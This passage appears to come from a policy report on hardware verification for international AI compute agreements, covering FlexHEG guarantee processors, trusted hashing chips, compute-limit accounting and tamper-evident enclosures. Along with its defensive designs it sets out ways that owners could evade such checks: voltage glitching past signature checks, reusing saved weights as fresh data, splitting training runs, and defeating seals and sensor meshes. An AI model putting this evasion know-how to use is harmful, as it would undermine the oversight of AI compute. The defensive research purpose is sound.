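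Flashbots, an organisation that works on cryptocurrency infrastructure, claims in *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* that a verifiable supply chain "is within reach". It divides the task into a verifiable design, a trusted reference for comparison, an analysis of the chip and a trustworthy examiner. Between rivals, the examiner is the hardest of these to find. Each side could use its own laboratory, but if one reported a trojan, the other could not repeat the test on the same chip and might say that its rival had invented the evidence. Both sides would therefore need to watch the examination and keep chips from the same batch for a second test.

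A contributor to *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on a Flashbots forum, thought that destructive methods seemed the most powerful and the hardest to build a protocol around. The contributor admitted to having read only a little on the subject, but the problem of repeating a test supports the point about protocols.

### Why a small circuit is easier to trust

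All of these checks become harder as the chip grows, but a hashing circuit can be small. The published formula for SHA-384 processes data in blocks of 1,024 bits, with 80 nearly identical rounds of arithmetic for each block. A simple circuit has to store the block, a 512-bit running result and a working copy of that result, which together take about 2,000 one-bit memory cells. At roughly 24 transistors per cell, plus the adders and control logic, the total is around 100,000 transistors.

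That is about 24 times as many as in the Princeton group's 1970s processor. But a chip with one billion transistors, the low end of the ACM Queue article's range for modern designs, would have ten thousand times as many as the hashing circuit. It would also contain many different circuits from different companies, and an examiner would have to understand them all.

Making the circuit faster takes more transistors but adds little complexity. A circuit that completes one round per clock cycle, at 500 million cycles a second, hashes 6.4 gigabits a second. To keep up with a 400-gigabit network link, the designers would need about 63 copies running in parallel, totaling about 6 million transistors. The copies are identical, so inspectors need to understand only one and confirm that the others match it.

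The parties could also use an older manufacturing process. Its larger features are easier to photograph, and more factories can make such chips, perhaps including some on each side. The chip would be slower, but the designers could compensate by including more copies of the circuit.

However, Cankaya points out that a device reading an optical fibre needs a sophisticated signal processor, in addition to the hashing circuit, to turn the light into bits. He estimates that securing the supply chain of such a processor takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country has to trust it. A tiny, fully checked hashing chip would still receive its data from a much less transparent part.

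### Custom chips or programmable logic

The parties could make a custom chip, whose circuit is fixed at the factory, or use an FPGA (field-programmable gate array). An FPGA contains a large grid of general-purpose logic blocks, which its user connects into a particular circuit by loading a file called a bitstream.

A manufacturer of ordinary FPGAs doesn't know what each one will be used for, which makes it harder to plant a trojan aimed at a governance module. Inspectors can buy the parts at random from many shops, and designers can correct a mistake without waiting for a factory to make new chips. Cankaya notes that FPGAs with hardened supply chains are already used in air-defence communication networks. He thinks FPGAs or similar chips could handle simple tasks such as comparing bits or reading file headers.

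With an FPGA, the parties have to check both the chip and the bitstream, the file that configures it. The chip is a large commercial product that neither side designed, so they still have to trust its vendor to some extent. The bitstream can change after the inspection, so the device must accept only files that both sides have approved, and the inspectors must be able to confirm which file is running. If closed software produced the bitstream, they also have to trust that software.

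A custom chip has no bitstream that someone could change, and examiners can compare photographs of it directly with the agreed layout. But everyone in the factory may know what it is for, and correcting an error means making a new batch. An FPGA therefore suits a prototype or an agreement that governments reach in a hurry. A custom chip becomes more attractive when the task is settled and the parties have time to supervise production.

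### Two chips that must agree

The parties may not need to trust the same chip. Each side can make its own, feed both the same data and compare the results. This works especially well for hashing because any given data has only one correct hash. If the verifier's chip changes even one bit of the hash to carry a secret message, its output will no longer match that of the prover's chip. The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues uses this approach so that the parties don't have to share a processor.

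A malicious chip can still leak information to the verifier by failing on purpose. Cankaya estimates that each deliberate fault could reveal one bit, and he wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate. Comparing results also provides no protection if both chips contain the same flaw, so the chips should come from different designers and factories.

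Engineers have only partly tested this idea on hardware. Cankaya cites SAFER PATH, a research system in which a small trusted component manages programs running on banks of untrusted processors. The designers intended the processors to be physically different, but their prototype used 30 identical cores on a single FPGA. The prototype demonstrated how the parts would work together, but not whether using different chips would protect against a trojan in one of them.

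A trusted chip could also check an untrusted one without repeating all its work. I-Connect007's *Cybersecurity Researchers Design a Chip that Checks for Sabotage* describes a design by Garg and colleagues in which an untrusted foundry makes the main processor and a trusted manufacturer makes a separate unit that verifies its results. Each rival could build its own verifying unit. These units would show that the results were correct but would not stop the main processor from leaking data through some other path.

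### Should anyone build a chip that both sides trust?

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want FlexHEG's checking chip, the guarantee processor, to be open source and auditable, with no hidden means of surveillance or control and no deliberate security flaws. They also want outsiders to be able to verify that it works as intended. If the accelerator's manufacturer built the guarantee processor into the main chip, it would be harder to tamper with but also harder to audit. They suggest placing it in separate blocks whose design the manufacturer could publish.

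Cankaya recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states are both meant to trust. He argues that proving a chip contains nothing hostile is extremely hard, especially when the adversary is one of the most capable states. He draws the same lesson from the history of nuclear information barriers, where he says nothing more complex than extremely minimal custom chips ever succeeded. He also wants a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months using existing parts.

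His recommendation allows for small, fixed-function chips. The disagreement is sharpest over the guarantee processor because Petrie and Aarne want it to run general-purpose programs, so that the parties can change the rules it enforces, and such a processor is harder to prove correct than a hashing circuit.

The evidence so far favours Cankaya and colleagues on timing. Petrie and Aarne hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, which looks unlikely while FlexHEG still lacks a prototype. Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single check suffices, so a trusted chip would require a system of supervision, sampling and imaging that rivals have yet to set up. But Cankaya and colleagues' alternative assumes that each side can make chips it trusts at home. A country without its own foundries would have to use another country's, so a jointly supervised factory may be the better option for it. Cankaya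 and colleagues also say that transparent designs and supply chains could add another layer of defence to their gateway.

The two approaches differ in what they do as well as in how quickly they can be deployed. A pair of hashing chips can record what an accelerator sent and received, so inspectors can discover a violation later. Petrie and Aarne also want AI developers to be able to make credible promises about future use, which requires a device that can stop the accelerator before it breaks a rule.

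## FlexHEG, a checking chip placed beside the accelerator

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) is a design that could both record what an accelerator does and block work that would break a rule. Each accelerator would share a sealed enclosure with a much smaller chip, the guarantee processor, which checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules. If the work complies, the guarantee processor signs a statement that the owner can show to others.

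David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, proposed the idea in August 2024 in a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*. The same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) assessed its feasibility in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. ARIA then commissioned three longer reports, which came out in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, a second report by Petrie and Aarne covers the engineering, and a third by Aarne and Petrie covers international agreements.

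### What the device must do, and what it owes its owner

The memo lists two critical requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the hardware. The people who set the rules should also be able to update them without changing the hardware, so the checking chip has to run general-purpose programs.

In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues expanded these into ten properties and eight practical constraints. The checking chip needs access to the accelerator's data and some control over its operation. It needs a reliable clock because some rules depend on dates. It also needs a secure way to communicate with the checking chips on other accelerators, because training a large model involves thousands of accelerators. The constraints include cooling, price, repairs and false alarms. By 2025 the list had grown to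 25 requirements.

The owner has a different concern, which is that the guarantee processor could leak the valuable secrets it would handle, including the weights of the owner's models (the numbers that a model learns in training). The interim report therefore rules out "phoning home", so the device would send nothing out without the owner's permission and review. It would need almost nothing from outside except new firmware, which the owner could compile from published source code and an agreed number of parties would have to sign. The device could then work in a data centre with no internet connection.

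An enemy might also use the device to sabotage the owner's hardware. An enemy who could trigger the tamper response remotely could destroy a whole data centre, so Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuits separate from the guarantee processor. Less visibly, the device could introduce small errors that slow down the owner's research, which Petrie and Aarne compare to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

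An owner could avoid a new rule by never installing it, so the parties might require each device to receive a new licence every three months. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a licence for general use is effectively a remote off-switch. To limit this power, they suggest a permanent set of basic rules that any device could return to, such as rules that always allow small clusters. However, nobody could correct a mistake in those rules without the owner's cooperation.

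Dalrymple's first version was meant to give owners more privacy. No authority would need to know who owned a device or where it was, and the memo presents the end of chip registries and human inspections as an advantage. Petrie and colleagues gave this up in 2025, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and many safety properties of AI models are still too vague for automatic checks, so some information has to go to people who can judge it. They also thought that nobody could justify fully trusting the tamper protection until the devices had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally and would need a list of owners and locations.

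This retreat is sensible, but it removes one of FlexHEG's advantages over simpler devices. Owners would still control which data left their machines, though a government could order them to hand over more.

### What the guarantee processor can measure

Petrie and Aarne consider five sources of information about an accelerator's work:

- **Memory.** High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the accelerator, holds the weights and intermediate results. NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read it directly, but its confidential computing mode blocks such reads, and an attacker might alter the data on their way to the guarantee processor.
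- **Instructions.** These show which operations the accelerator received, which is useful only if it carries them out faithfully.
- **Network traffic.** This shows how accelerators work together, and a device on the data path can record it without the accelerator's help.
- **Performance counters.** The accelerator keeps its own totals of operations and memory use.
- **Power use.** Falsifying it requires physical changes to the hardware, but it gives only a rough idea of the work.

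To hide something, an attacker would have to falsify all the available sources consistently. The guarantee processor can also repeat some of the accelerator's work itself. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerator, which contains 192 similar processing blocks. They estimate that an accelerator runs about ten kernels (small programs) a second, or 864,000 a day, so the guarantee processor could repeat about 4,500 of them a day. If one kernel in a thousand were false, a random sample of this size would have a 99% chance of including at least one false kernel. But the check works only if the guarantee processor can read the true inputs and results from the accelerator's memory.

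This kind of sampling requires a description of what each kernel should have done. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare every operation as it happens, creating a record of how the cluster produced each result. They consider this the most significant breakthrough a FlexHEG project could achieve, but one that needs a lot of research. At 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 would produce a gigabyte of records every second, so the guarantee processors would have to analyse the record in parts and pass on summaries.

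### Four ways to add it to an accelerator

The design could use new hardware built into the accelerator, hardware added afterwards, new firmware for existing parts, or ordinary software.

| Version | Security | Time to deploy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | Highest, with the best access to data | 3.7–7.9 years after the vendor starts work | Redesign of every leading accelerator |
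| Retrofitted hardware | Lower, because an attacker can disconnect it more easily | 2–4 years if integration is easy | New device for each server; extra supply-chain checks |
| Firmware only | Limited by protections already in the chip | Possibly within the same 2–4 years, with the manufacturer's help | Engineering work, but no new hardware |
| Software only | Weakest against an owner with physical access | Near term | Development and audits |

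Petrie and Aarne estimated the wait for both the integrated and retrofitted versions. For the integrated version, a vendor might need one to four years to add the guarantee processor to all its leading designs. The old accelerators would then remain useful for advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The wait would be longer if the number of new chips grew more slowly, because the old ones would take longer to become obsolete.

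An integrated guarantee processor is harder to tamper with but harder to audit. It also prevents smugglers from diverting accelerators before the processor has been added. It could not help with accelerators already on sale.

The firmware version would reprogram processors already in the hardware. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly have between 10 and 40 small control processors each, some with wide access to the rest of the chip. Since secure boot accepts only signed firmware, the manufacturer would have to take part. A skilled attacker with physical access might still bypass the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage during the check.

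The software version would rely on confidential computing, so it would miss anything the owner ran outside the protected environment. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on signed records of how a model was trained.

Petrie and Aarne do not price the four versions separately. As a rough guide, they think owners might accept an increase in data-centre costs of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with support from the highest level. Encryption accounts for part of the cost. On an H100, they estimate that it would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the accelerator's capacity for traffic to the wider network, 3% for the faster links between neighbouring accelerators, and 11% for all traffic to and from memory. This favours placing the guarantee processor further from the chip, although it would then have access to less of the accelerator's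 data.

### A compute limit from start to finish

Suppose a treaty limits each model to 10²⁶ operations, and an owner wants to train one on 10,000 accelerators. At the speed per chip that Gloria Z assumes, the cluster would reach the limit in about 100 days.

For this task Petrie and Aarne favour an interlock, a checking component that data must pass through on the accelerator's main data path. They would build it into the network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. These cards already have programmable processors and encryption hardware and can handle up to 800 gigabits a second. Another company can also replace them, as Amazon does in its NVIDIA racks.

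The owner first declares which devices will take part and where each will send data. Each guarantee processor reads this list to find its recipients and looks up their public keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only the device's private key can decrypt it. The parties could give each device its own copy of the key table, or they could require it to request permission from an outside authority, which would then learn the layout of every cluster before work began.

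Each guarantee processor next creates a random session key for its outgoing data, encrypts the key separately for each approved recipient, and sends it to them. From then on, its network card encrypts everything the accelerator sends, so machines outside the declared cluster can't read the traffic. Using one session key per sender saves work because accelerators often send the same data to many others. But someone who breaks into one device could read, or even forge, the traffic of every sender whose key that device holds.

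The operators then switch each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory, and the guarantee processor starts a log with a new session number and a count of zero. The count rises as the accelerator works, though it may rely on the accelerator's own performance counters. Every message to another accelerator begins with a copy of the sender's log. The receiving processor adds any sources missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for sources that appear in both.

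Each accelerator has its own entry in the log because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the data back with a total of 3,000. If A then adds its own 2,000, it gets 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for 10,000 accelerators would take about 0.3 megabytes, very little beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

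A long message creates a small loophole, because the accelerator could keep working on the end of it after sending the log. The sender therefore adds an allowance for operations during transmission, and the guarantee processor stops the message if the accelerator exceeds that allowance.

Data from outside the cluster create a much larger loophole. An owner could stop training just below the limit, save the weights, and load them into a new run as ordinary training data, which would count as having taken no operations to produce. To prevent this, the guarantee processor hashes everything that enters the cluster and adds the hash to the log. An auditor can later confirm that people produced the data with that hash. Alternatively, the rules could admit only data whose hash an auditor had recorded at least three months earlier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an owner trying to reach 10²⁷ operations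 through repeated runs would then need at least 30 months.

If the next step would take the total past 10²⁶ operations, the guarantee processor blocks it by not passing on the data. The accelerators could continue separately, but the joint training run would be over. If training ends below the limit, the guarantee processor signs a certificate for the finished model. It can reduce the detailed log to a single statement that the model with a certain hash took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the verifier doesn't learn the exact number or how the owner trained the model.

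An owner could also use these certificates to show that it had trained no larger model. It would need certificates for all the work in its data centres, and that work plus idle time would have to account for the full capacity of the accelerators. The argument fails if some accelerators are missing from the list.

The network card carries only part of the traffic. In NVIDIA's NVL72 system, 72 accelerators exchange data over NVLink, a much faster network that bypasses the cards. The accelerators also receive instructions from processors in the same server. If the interlock were in the network card, the designers would probably have to seal the whole rack and count the work of all 72 accelerators together. The servers' separate connections to the internet and to stored data would also need an interlock.

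An accurate count can also understate a system's abilities. An owner might train several smaller models, each below the limit, and combine them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable model. The guarantee processors would detect no traffic between the separate training runs. Petrie and colleagues reply that dividing the system this way should make it less capable, and that regulators could look for groups of similar runs. Both points are plausible, but someone would need to measure the loss in ability before setting a limit that relied on it.

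### What outsiders can audit

Designers of an open-source guarantee processor could build on existing open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a trustworthy design for the processor would take 10 to 40 person-years.

The parties could also take over the list of genuine devices, which the vendor controls in confidential computing. Every party that monitors the production of guarantee processors would publish its own table of the processors' public keys, and anyone could compare the tables. Certificates would no longer depend on a single company's claim that a key belongs to a real device.

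The accelerator would remain closed, including its circuits, firmware and the driver software that translates kernels into machine instructions. The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the designers of the guarantee processor need less information from the vendor. This works well for rules about traffic, such as which accelerators may exchange data, but a limit on operations still requires some measure of what happens inside the accelerator.

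Petrie and Aarne suggest opening only the part of the network card that runs the checks, while the fast networking circuits could stay with the card's manufacturer. They also consider reprogramming existing cards, such as NVIDIA's ConnectX or Amazon's Nitro. That would be quicker, but a rival state would again have to trust a closed American product, and ConnectX would come from the same vendor as the accelerator.

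Some network switches also process the data they carry, for example by adding up results from many accelerators, but they can't do this with encrypted data. These switches would therefore need guarantee processors of their own, or the owner would have to give up that feature.

### Prototypes and funding

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, with open hardware and software. It was expected to cost less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor, and was not intended to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025 there was a prototype that used detailed measurements of power consumption. The memo had expressed hope for convincing prototypes of complete "guaranteeable chips" by the end of 2025, but none appeared by then. Measuring power is a useful start, but it tests none of the harder parts, such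 as the encrypted cluster or the limit on operations.

ARIA's commission paid for reports. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building a version that works with leading accelerators would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and sophisticated checks and combining the parts would take more. A large AI data centre costs far more than this, so money need not be the main obstacle if a government wants the device.

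### Objections and replies

Cankaya's advice against general-purpose chips that two rival states must both trust applies directly to the guarantee processor. If someone rigged its random-number generator, they could predict its session keys and decrypt any traffic they recorded. The owner would not notice, because predictable keys can look as random as good ones. As a possible precedent, Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers.

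They suggest that designers from both sides work together and justify every choice in detail, so that an unexplained feature would stand out. If the two sides couldn't cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway pairs its hashing chips in the same way. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, using two processors raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude.

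Comparing the outputs of two processors, one from each side, is a good answer to the problem of relying on a single chip, but it has its own problems. Both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. A faulty or hostile processor could also stop the accelerator by disagreeing with the other. Adding a third processor and taking a majority vote would help, but the rivals would need to agree on who made it. Comparing keys is also harder than comparing hashes, because two honest chips would choose different random keys. The designers could combine a random number from each chip, so that neither side could choose the result alone.

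Vendors are another obstacle, since they have little reason to redesign their products for a treaty that doesn't exist. Petrie and Aarne chose the network card partly because other companies can make it, but they admit that a large deployment would still need substantial help from accelerator designers or data-centre operators. The largest cloud companies have their own network hardware and encryption, which would be costly to replace. Petrie and colleagues expect commercial demand to help, because AI companies want to protect their models from theft and governments want to know where exported chips are. They also suggest that governments require tamper protection and attestation in the chips they buy. Commercial demand and purchasing rules would probably first improve the vendors' own security features, which a rival state would have no more reason to trust than before.

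The time needed may be the most serious problem. If a well-funded project had started in October 2026, the retrofitted version would be ready between late 2028 and late 2030, provided that integration was easy. On the same assumption, integrated hardware would replace older accelerators between mid-2030 and 2034. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG could arrive too late, and that simpler methods might make it unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough. They still think the research is worthwhile, because better hardware security has other uses and even a few trusted machines would allow joint tests of AI models.

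They also describe an improvised version that governments could use sooner. It would combine existing confidential computing with a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a server or a small group of servers. Locks, tamper-evident seals, simple sensors and cameras would provide most of the physical protection. Inspectors from a rival state would not have watched the chips being made, so Petrie and colleagues regard this as a temporary solution while the two sides review the design and take samples apart.

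## Sealed enclosures around AI servers

An owner who could reach the wires between an accelerator and its guarantee processor could disconnect the processor or feed it false readings. Every hardware version of FlexHEG therefore needs an enclosure around both. Simpler modules have the same problem, because an owner could bypass a device that monitors one network cable by plugging in a second.

Sealed enclosures around AI servers have to guard against the equipment's owner, whereas most physical security protects the owner's equipment from intruders. A state that owns the data centre controls the building and has years to practise on spare enclosures until it can open one without leaving a trace, while a burglar may have only minutes before the guards arrive.

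How strong an enclosure must be depends on what the owner has promised. If inspectors only want to check past work, seals may be enough, because Petrie and Aarne ask only that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. If the owner has made a promise about future use, the enclosure must be tamper-responsive, with sensors that have their own power supply.

### Seals that are hard to copy

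The simplest seal is a sticker over a joint or screw. It tears when someone opens the case, but an attacker can replace it with an identical one. According to bunniestudios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, an article about a handheld device, even holographic stickers are not hard to get for someone with the right contacts.

A better seal contains a random pattern, such as the fibres in paper or the glitter in nail polish painted over a seam. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and compares the photograph with the seal on the next visit. Breaking the seal disturbs the pattern, which is extremely difficult to restore. Seeing the photograph doesn't make the seal easier for the owner to copy.

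Independent testers have defeated many common seals, apparently including some from the Cold War. A seal protects only the joint it covers, so an attacker might cut through the back of the enclosure and repair it afterwards. Inspectors have to examine the walls too. Seals also can't alert inspectors to tampering between visits.

### Walls that detect a drill

An enclosure can also monitor itself. A thin conducting track winds back and forth along its walls, leaving only narrow gaps, and a small circuit inside continuously measures the track's electrical resistance. If a drill cuts the track, the current stops. A careful attacker would first attach a wire to carry the current around the part to be cut, but this shortens the path and lowers the resistance.

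That change is harder to detect in a large enclosure. With one pass of track every half millimetre, a box of 10 by 7 by 2 centimetres, about the size of a small circuit card, would need 42 metres of track, and bypassing 10 centimetres of it would lower the resistance by 0.24%. A rack 2.2 metres high, 1.1 metres deep and 0.6 metres wide would need nearly 18 kilometres, and the same bypass would lower the resistance by only 0.0006%. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% with each degree Celsius, so warming by less than one degree would hide even the larger change. Designers can avoid this problem by dividing the track into many short sections and comparing neighbouring ones, which warm up together.

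Another method measures capacitance, the ability of nearby conductors to store electric charge. Capacitance changes when a metal tool comes close, so the circuit may detect an attack before the tool cuts anything. Researchers have also measured how radio waves travel inside an enclosure, but they tested their prototype only against metal probes.

Petrie and Aarne suggest further sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances, temperature and rapid changes in temperature. Several sensors should be able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't stop it by disabling one. The sensors need a battery, since the owner can cut the power.

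A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids the need for a battery by deriving a secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in an object. That object could be the conducting mesh itself, which the device would measure at each startup to compute its key. A damaged mesh gives different measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key it needs to sign reports or decrypt data.

Deriving the key from a PUF has several weaknesses. Computing the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in roughly a millisecond. While the device uses the key, it also passes through ordinary wires and memory cells, where an attacker might read it. To stop someone from using an accelerator after a break-in, the key would have to protect something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. But one disloyal employee at the manufacturer could leak an unprotected copy of the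 firmware, which would work on every device. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining a PUF with active sensors.

### What cryptographic coprocessors have shown

Sensing enclosures already protect cryptographic coprocessors, small computers that store and use secret keys for banks and other organisations. Makers can have them certified under FIPS 140, an American government standard with four levels. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering. At level 3, the device must also erase its secrets if someone opens a cover. At level 4, it must detect penetration from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

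In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified at level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM coprocessor. This is encouraging, but a lack of published attacks is weak evidence about what a state laboratory could do in secret.

The makers also reveal little about how the protection works, because attackers have more of an advantage in hardware than in cryptography. This secrecy makes the devices awkward models for a jointly built module, whose owner would know where every sensor is.

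### Heat, cables and repairs

A coprocessor gives off little heat, so its maker can wrap it completely in a protective layer. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so any such layer between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. The plastic film common in flexible circuits conducts heat too poorly. By a rough calculation, a 0.05-millimetre film over about 16 square centimetres of silicon would make the chip some 190 degrees hotter than its cooler.

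The alternative is to enclose the cooler as well, which requires a way to move heat through the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam. The foam would leave no straight path for a probe, and radio sensors could monitor its shape. Liquid-cooled systems could run pipes through a similar layer. They could also keep a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to the building's cooling water at the wall.

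Data cables need openings too, and an attacker can tap or alter any unencrypted data that leaves the enclosure. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring accelerators over NVLink and 128 gigabytes with the rest of the server. A wall around each accelerator would leave the NVLink traffic outside, so it would have to be encrypted, which takes computing power, while a wall around the whole rack would keep it inside. Either wall would need separate shielding to block hidden signals.

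Routine repairs may be the hardest problem. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 14 failures a day, and a dishonest owner could hide a break-in among the repairs. Petrie and Aarne therefore want maintenance procedures that prevent this.

Putting spare accelerators inside the enclosure, as solid-state drives include spare memory, would reduce the need to open it. If a rack needs 72 working accelerators and starts with 80, there is a 98% chance that at least 72 will still work after a year at the same failure rate. But the owner would have to buy 11% more accelerators, well above the 5% increase in data-centre cost that Petrie and Aarne think owners might accept under regulation. Pumps, switches and power supplies would also fail. Spares also work better in NVIDIA's NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches and the rest can work around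 a failure, than in the grid that links Google's TPUs, where a failed chip interferes with the routing of data.

### Where to put the wall

The table compares four boundaries for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, assuming eight per server, 72 per rack and, again, a failure rate of 5% a year. The fourth column gives the chance that at least one accelerator in the enclosure fails.

| Boundary | Enclosures, each with at least one seal | Break-ins needed to free 1% of the cluster | Chance of a failure inside within a year | What stays outside |
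|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5% | Circuit board, server processor, network card, all links between accelerators |
| Accelerator board | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5% | Server processor, network card, all links between accelerators |
| Server | 12,500 | 125 | 34% | Links between servers, rack switches |
| Rack | 1,389 | 14 | 98% | Links between racks, connections to storage and the internet |

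Small enclosures make repairs simpler, since the owner can replace the whole sealed unit without opening it. Inspectors would still have to account for the old units, because the owner could otherwise repair them and run them elsewhere. A chip-sized enclosure can also be installed early in the supply chain, and tampering with it would probably take specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam. But it has to fit one model of accelerator closely, so it would take longer to develop.

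Large enclosures are quicker to design, especially if they match standard rack dimensions. They also reduce the number of seals inspectors must photograph, but an attacker has fewer enclosures to open. Suppose each break-in has a 1% chance of leaving a mark that inspectors will certainly notice. An attacker who had to open 1,000 chip enclosures to free 1% of the cluster would almost certainly be exposed. The chance of exposure would be 72% if the enclosures were around servers, and only 13% if they were around racks.

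The choice of boundary also depends on the attacker's budget. According to a recent security standard for AI data centres, the most capable states will spend up to 1 billion dollars on a top-priority operation. That would allow 1 million dollars per break-in at the chip boundary and about 71 million at the rack boundary. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device. Knowing that cost would largely settle the choice of boundary, but measuring it would require a serious attempt to break real enclosures.

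For an early agreement, enclosing individual servers looks like a reasonable compromise where each server's accelerators form a self-contained group. For the NVL72, the enclosure probably has to go around the rack.

### Who might build one

Petrie and Aarne put the enclosure first among their proposed FlexHEG projects. They want a tamper-evident design that data centres could add to existing accelerators within 1 to 3 years and estimate that adapting known methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. The team would study how data centres do repairs, choose among seals, locks and cameras, and test the most promising combination in realistic conditions. Ideally, outside specialists would then try to break it.

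The estimate seems plausible because the design relies on existing techniques and aims only for what Petrie and Aarne call a minimal level of tamper evidence. The estimate covers designing the enclosures, not manufacturing and installing thousands of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a tamper-responsive version able to withstand attacks by a state could be a separate project, perhaps with help from governments that have classified knowledge of the subject. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. The report grew out of a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

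TamperSec is developing enclosures commercially. In a job advertisement for work that included prototyping and designing sensor layers, jonathan h writes that the company's product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, and so stops attackers from stealing model weights or disabling governance features on the chip. These are the maker's claims, and a treaty partner would want an independent laboratory to attack several samples before relying on them.

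*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI companies have their own reasons to want such products. It is a preliminary draft covering measures with long lead times for Security Level 5 (SL5), which is meant to withstand the most capable states. NIST (2026) included a talk on the standard in the programme of a workshop on AI data-centre security.

For the systems that hold the most valuable models, Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection wherever an accelerator handles unencrypted data, including its computing cores. They do not specify which sensors or seals. They want companies to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Racks must also sit in shielded enclosures that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The draft leaves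 open whether the most sensitive systems need separation by rack, room or building.

Thiergart and colleagues note that chip companies need to hear about new requirements before they finish a design. Pressure from AI companies could therefore produce better enclosures sooner than a treaty would. But SL5 protects the owner, and its draft lets the company's own security chief approve the building, which would not reassure a rival government. An enclosure made for this market might also let the owner open it and restore its keys, which the owner of a governance module must not be able to do alone.

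### Several layers at once

Petrie and Aarne suggest combining different kinds of seals and sensors because they do not expect any one to be perfect. If a seal, a mesh and a camera each had a 50% chance of revealing a break-in and failed independently, at least one would reveal it 87.5% of the time. But an owner who controls the building's power, camera network and staff might defeat several at once, so some layers should not depend on the owner.

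One layer can also keep inspectors from checking another. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a device for storing keys whose inner module is coated in epoxy resin. The coating would show signs of tampering, but the outer seal prevents anyone from inspecting it. Designers of an AI enclosure might need to add a window or agree to let inspectors open a few randomly chosen units.

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne extends the boundary to the entire data centre. Tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could view and entry controls that they could verify would supplement the security features in the hardware. Inspectors have long used seals and continuous video to monitor nuclear material, and most data centres already have cameras. Ordinary repairs would not breach a boundary drawn around the whole building, though someone would still have to watch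 the people doing them.

This is in tension with the SL5 draft, which bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from its most secure areas. The ban targets conferencing equipment, but a camera that sent pictures to a foreign government would raise the same fear of leaks. Cameras could instead face only the doors and the outside of the enclosures, with recordings kept on site for inspectors to view.

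Guards make the other layers more useful, because an alarm matters only if someone responds. The American rules for secure rooms that Thiergart and colleagues adapt require a response within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the occupants store secret material. Thiergart and colleagues also want two authorised people present at all times in the most secure areas. In an agreement between rivals, the guards could not all work for the owner, and the agreement would have to settle who applies and inspects the seals.

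An enclosure that nobody can open still needs a cable to the outside so that the owner can load data and deliver results. Seals and sensors can show that there is no other cable, but only a device on the cable can check what passes through it.

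## A gateway that fingerprints all traffic entering and leaving a data centre

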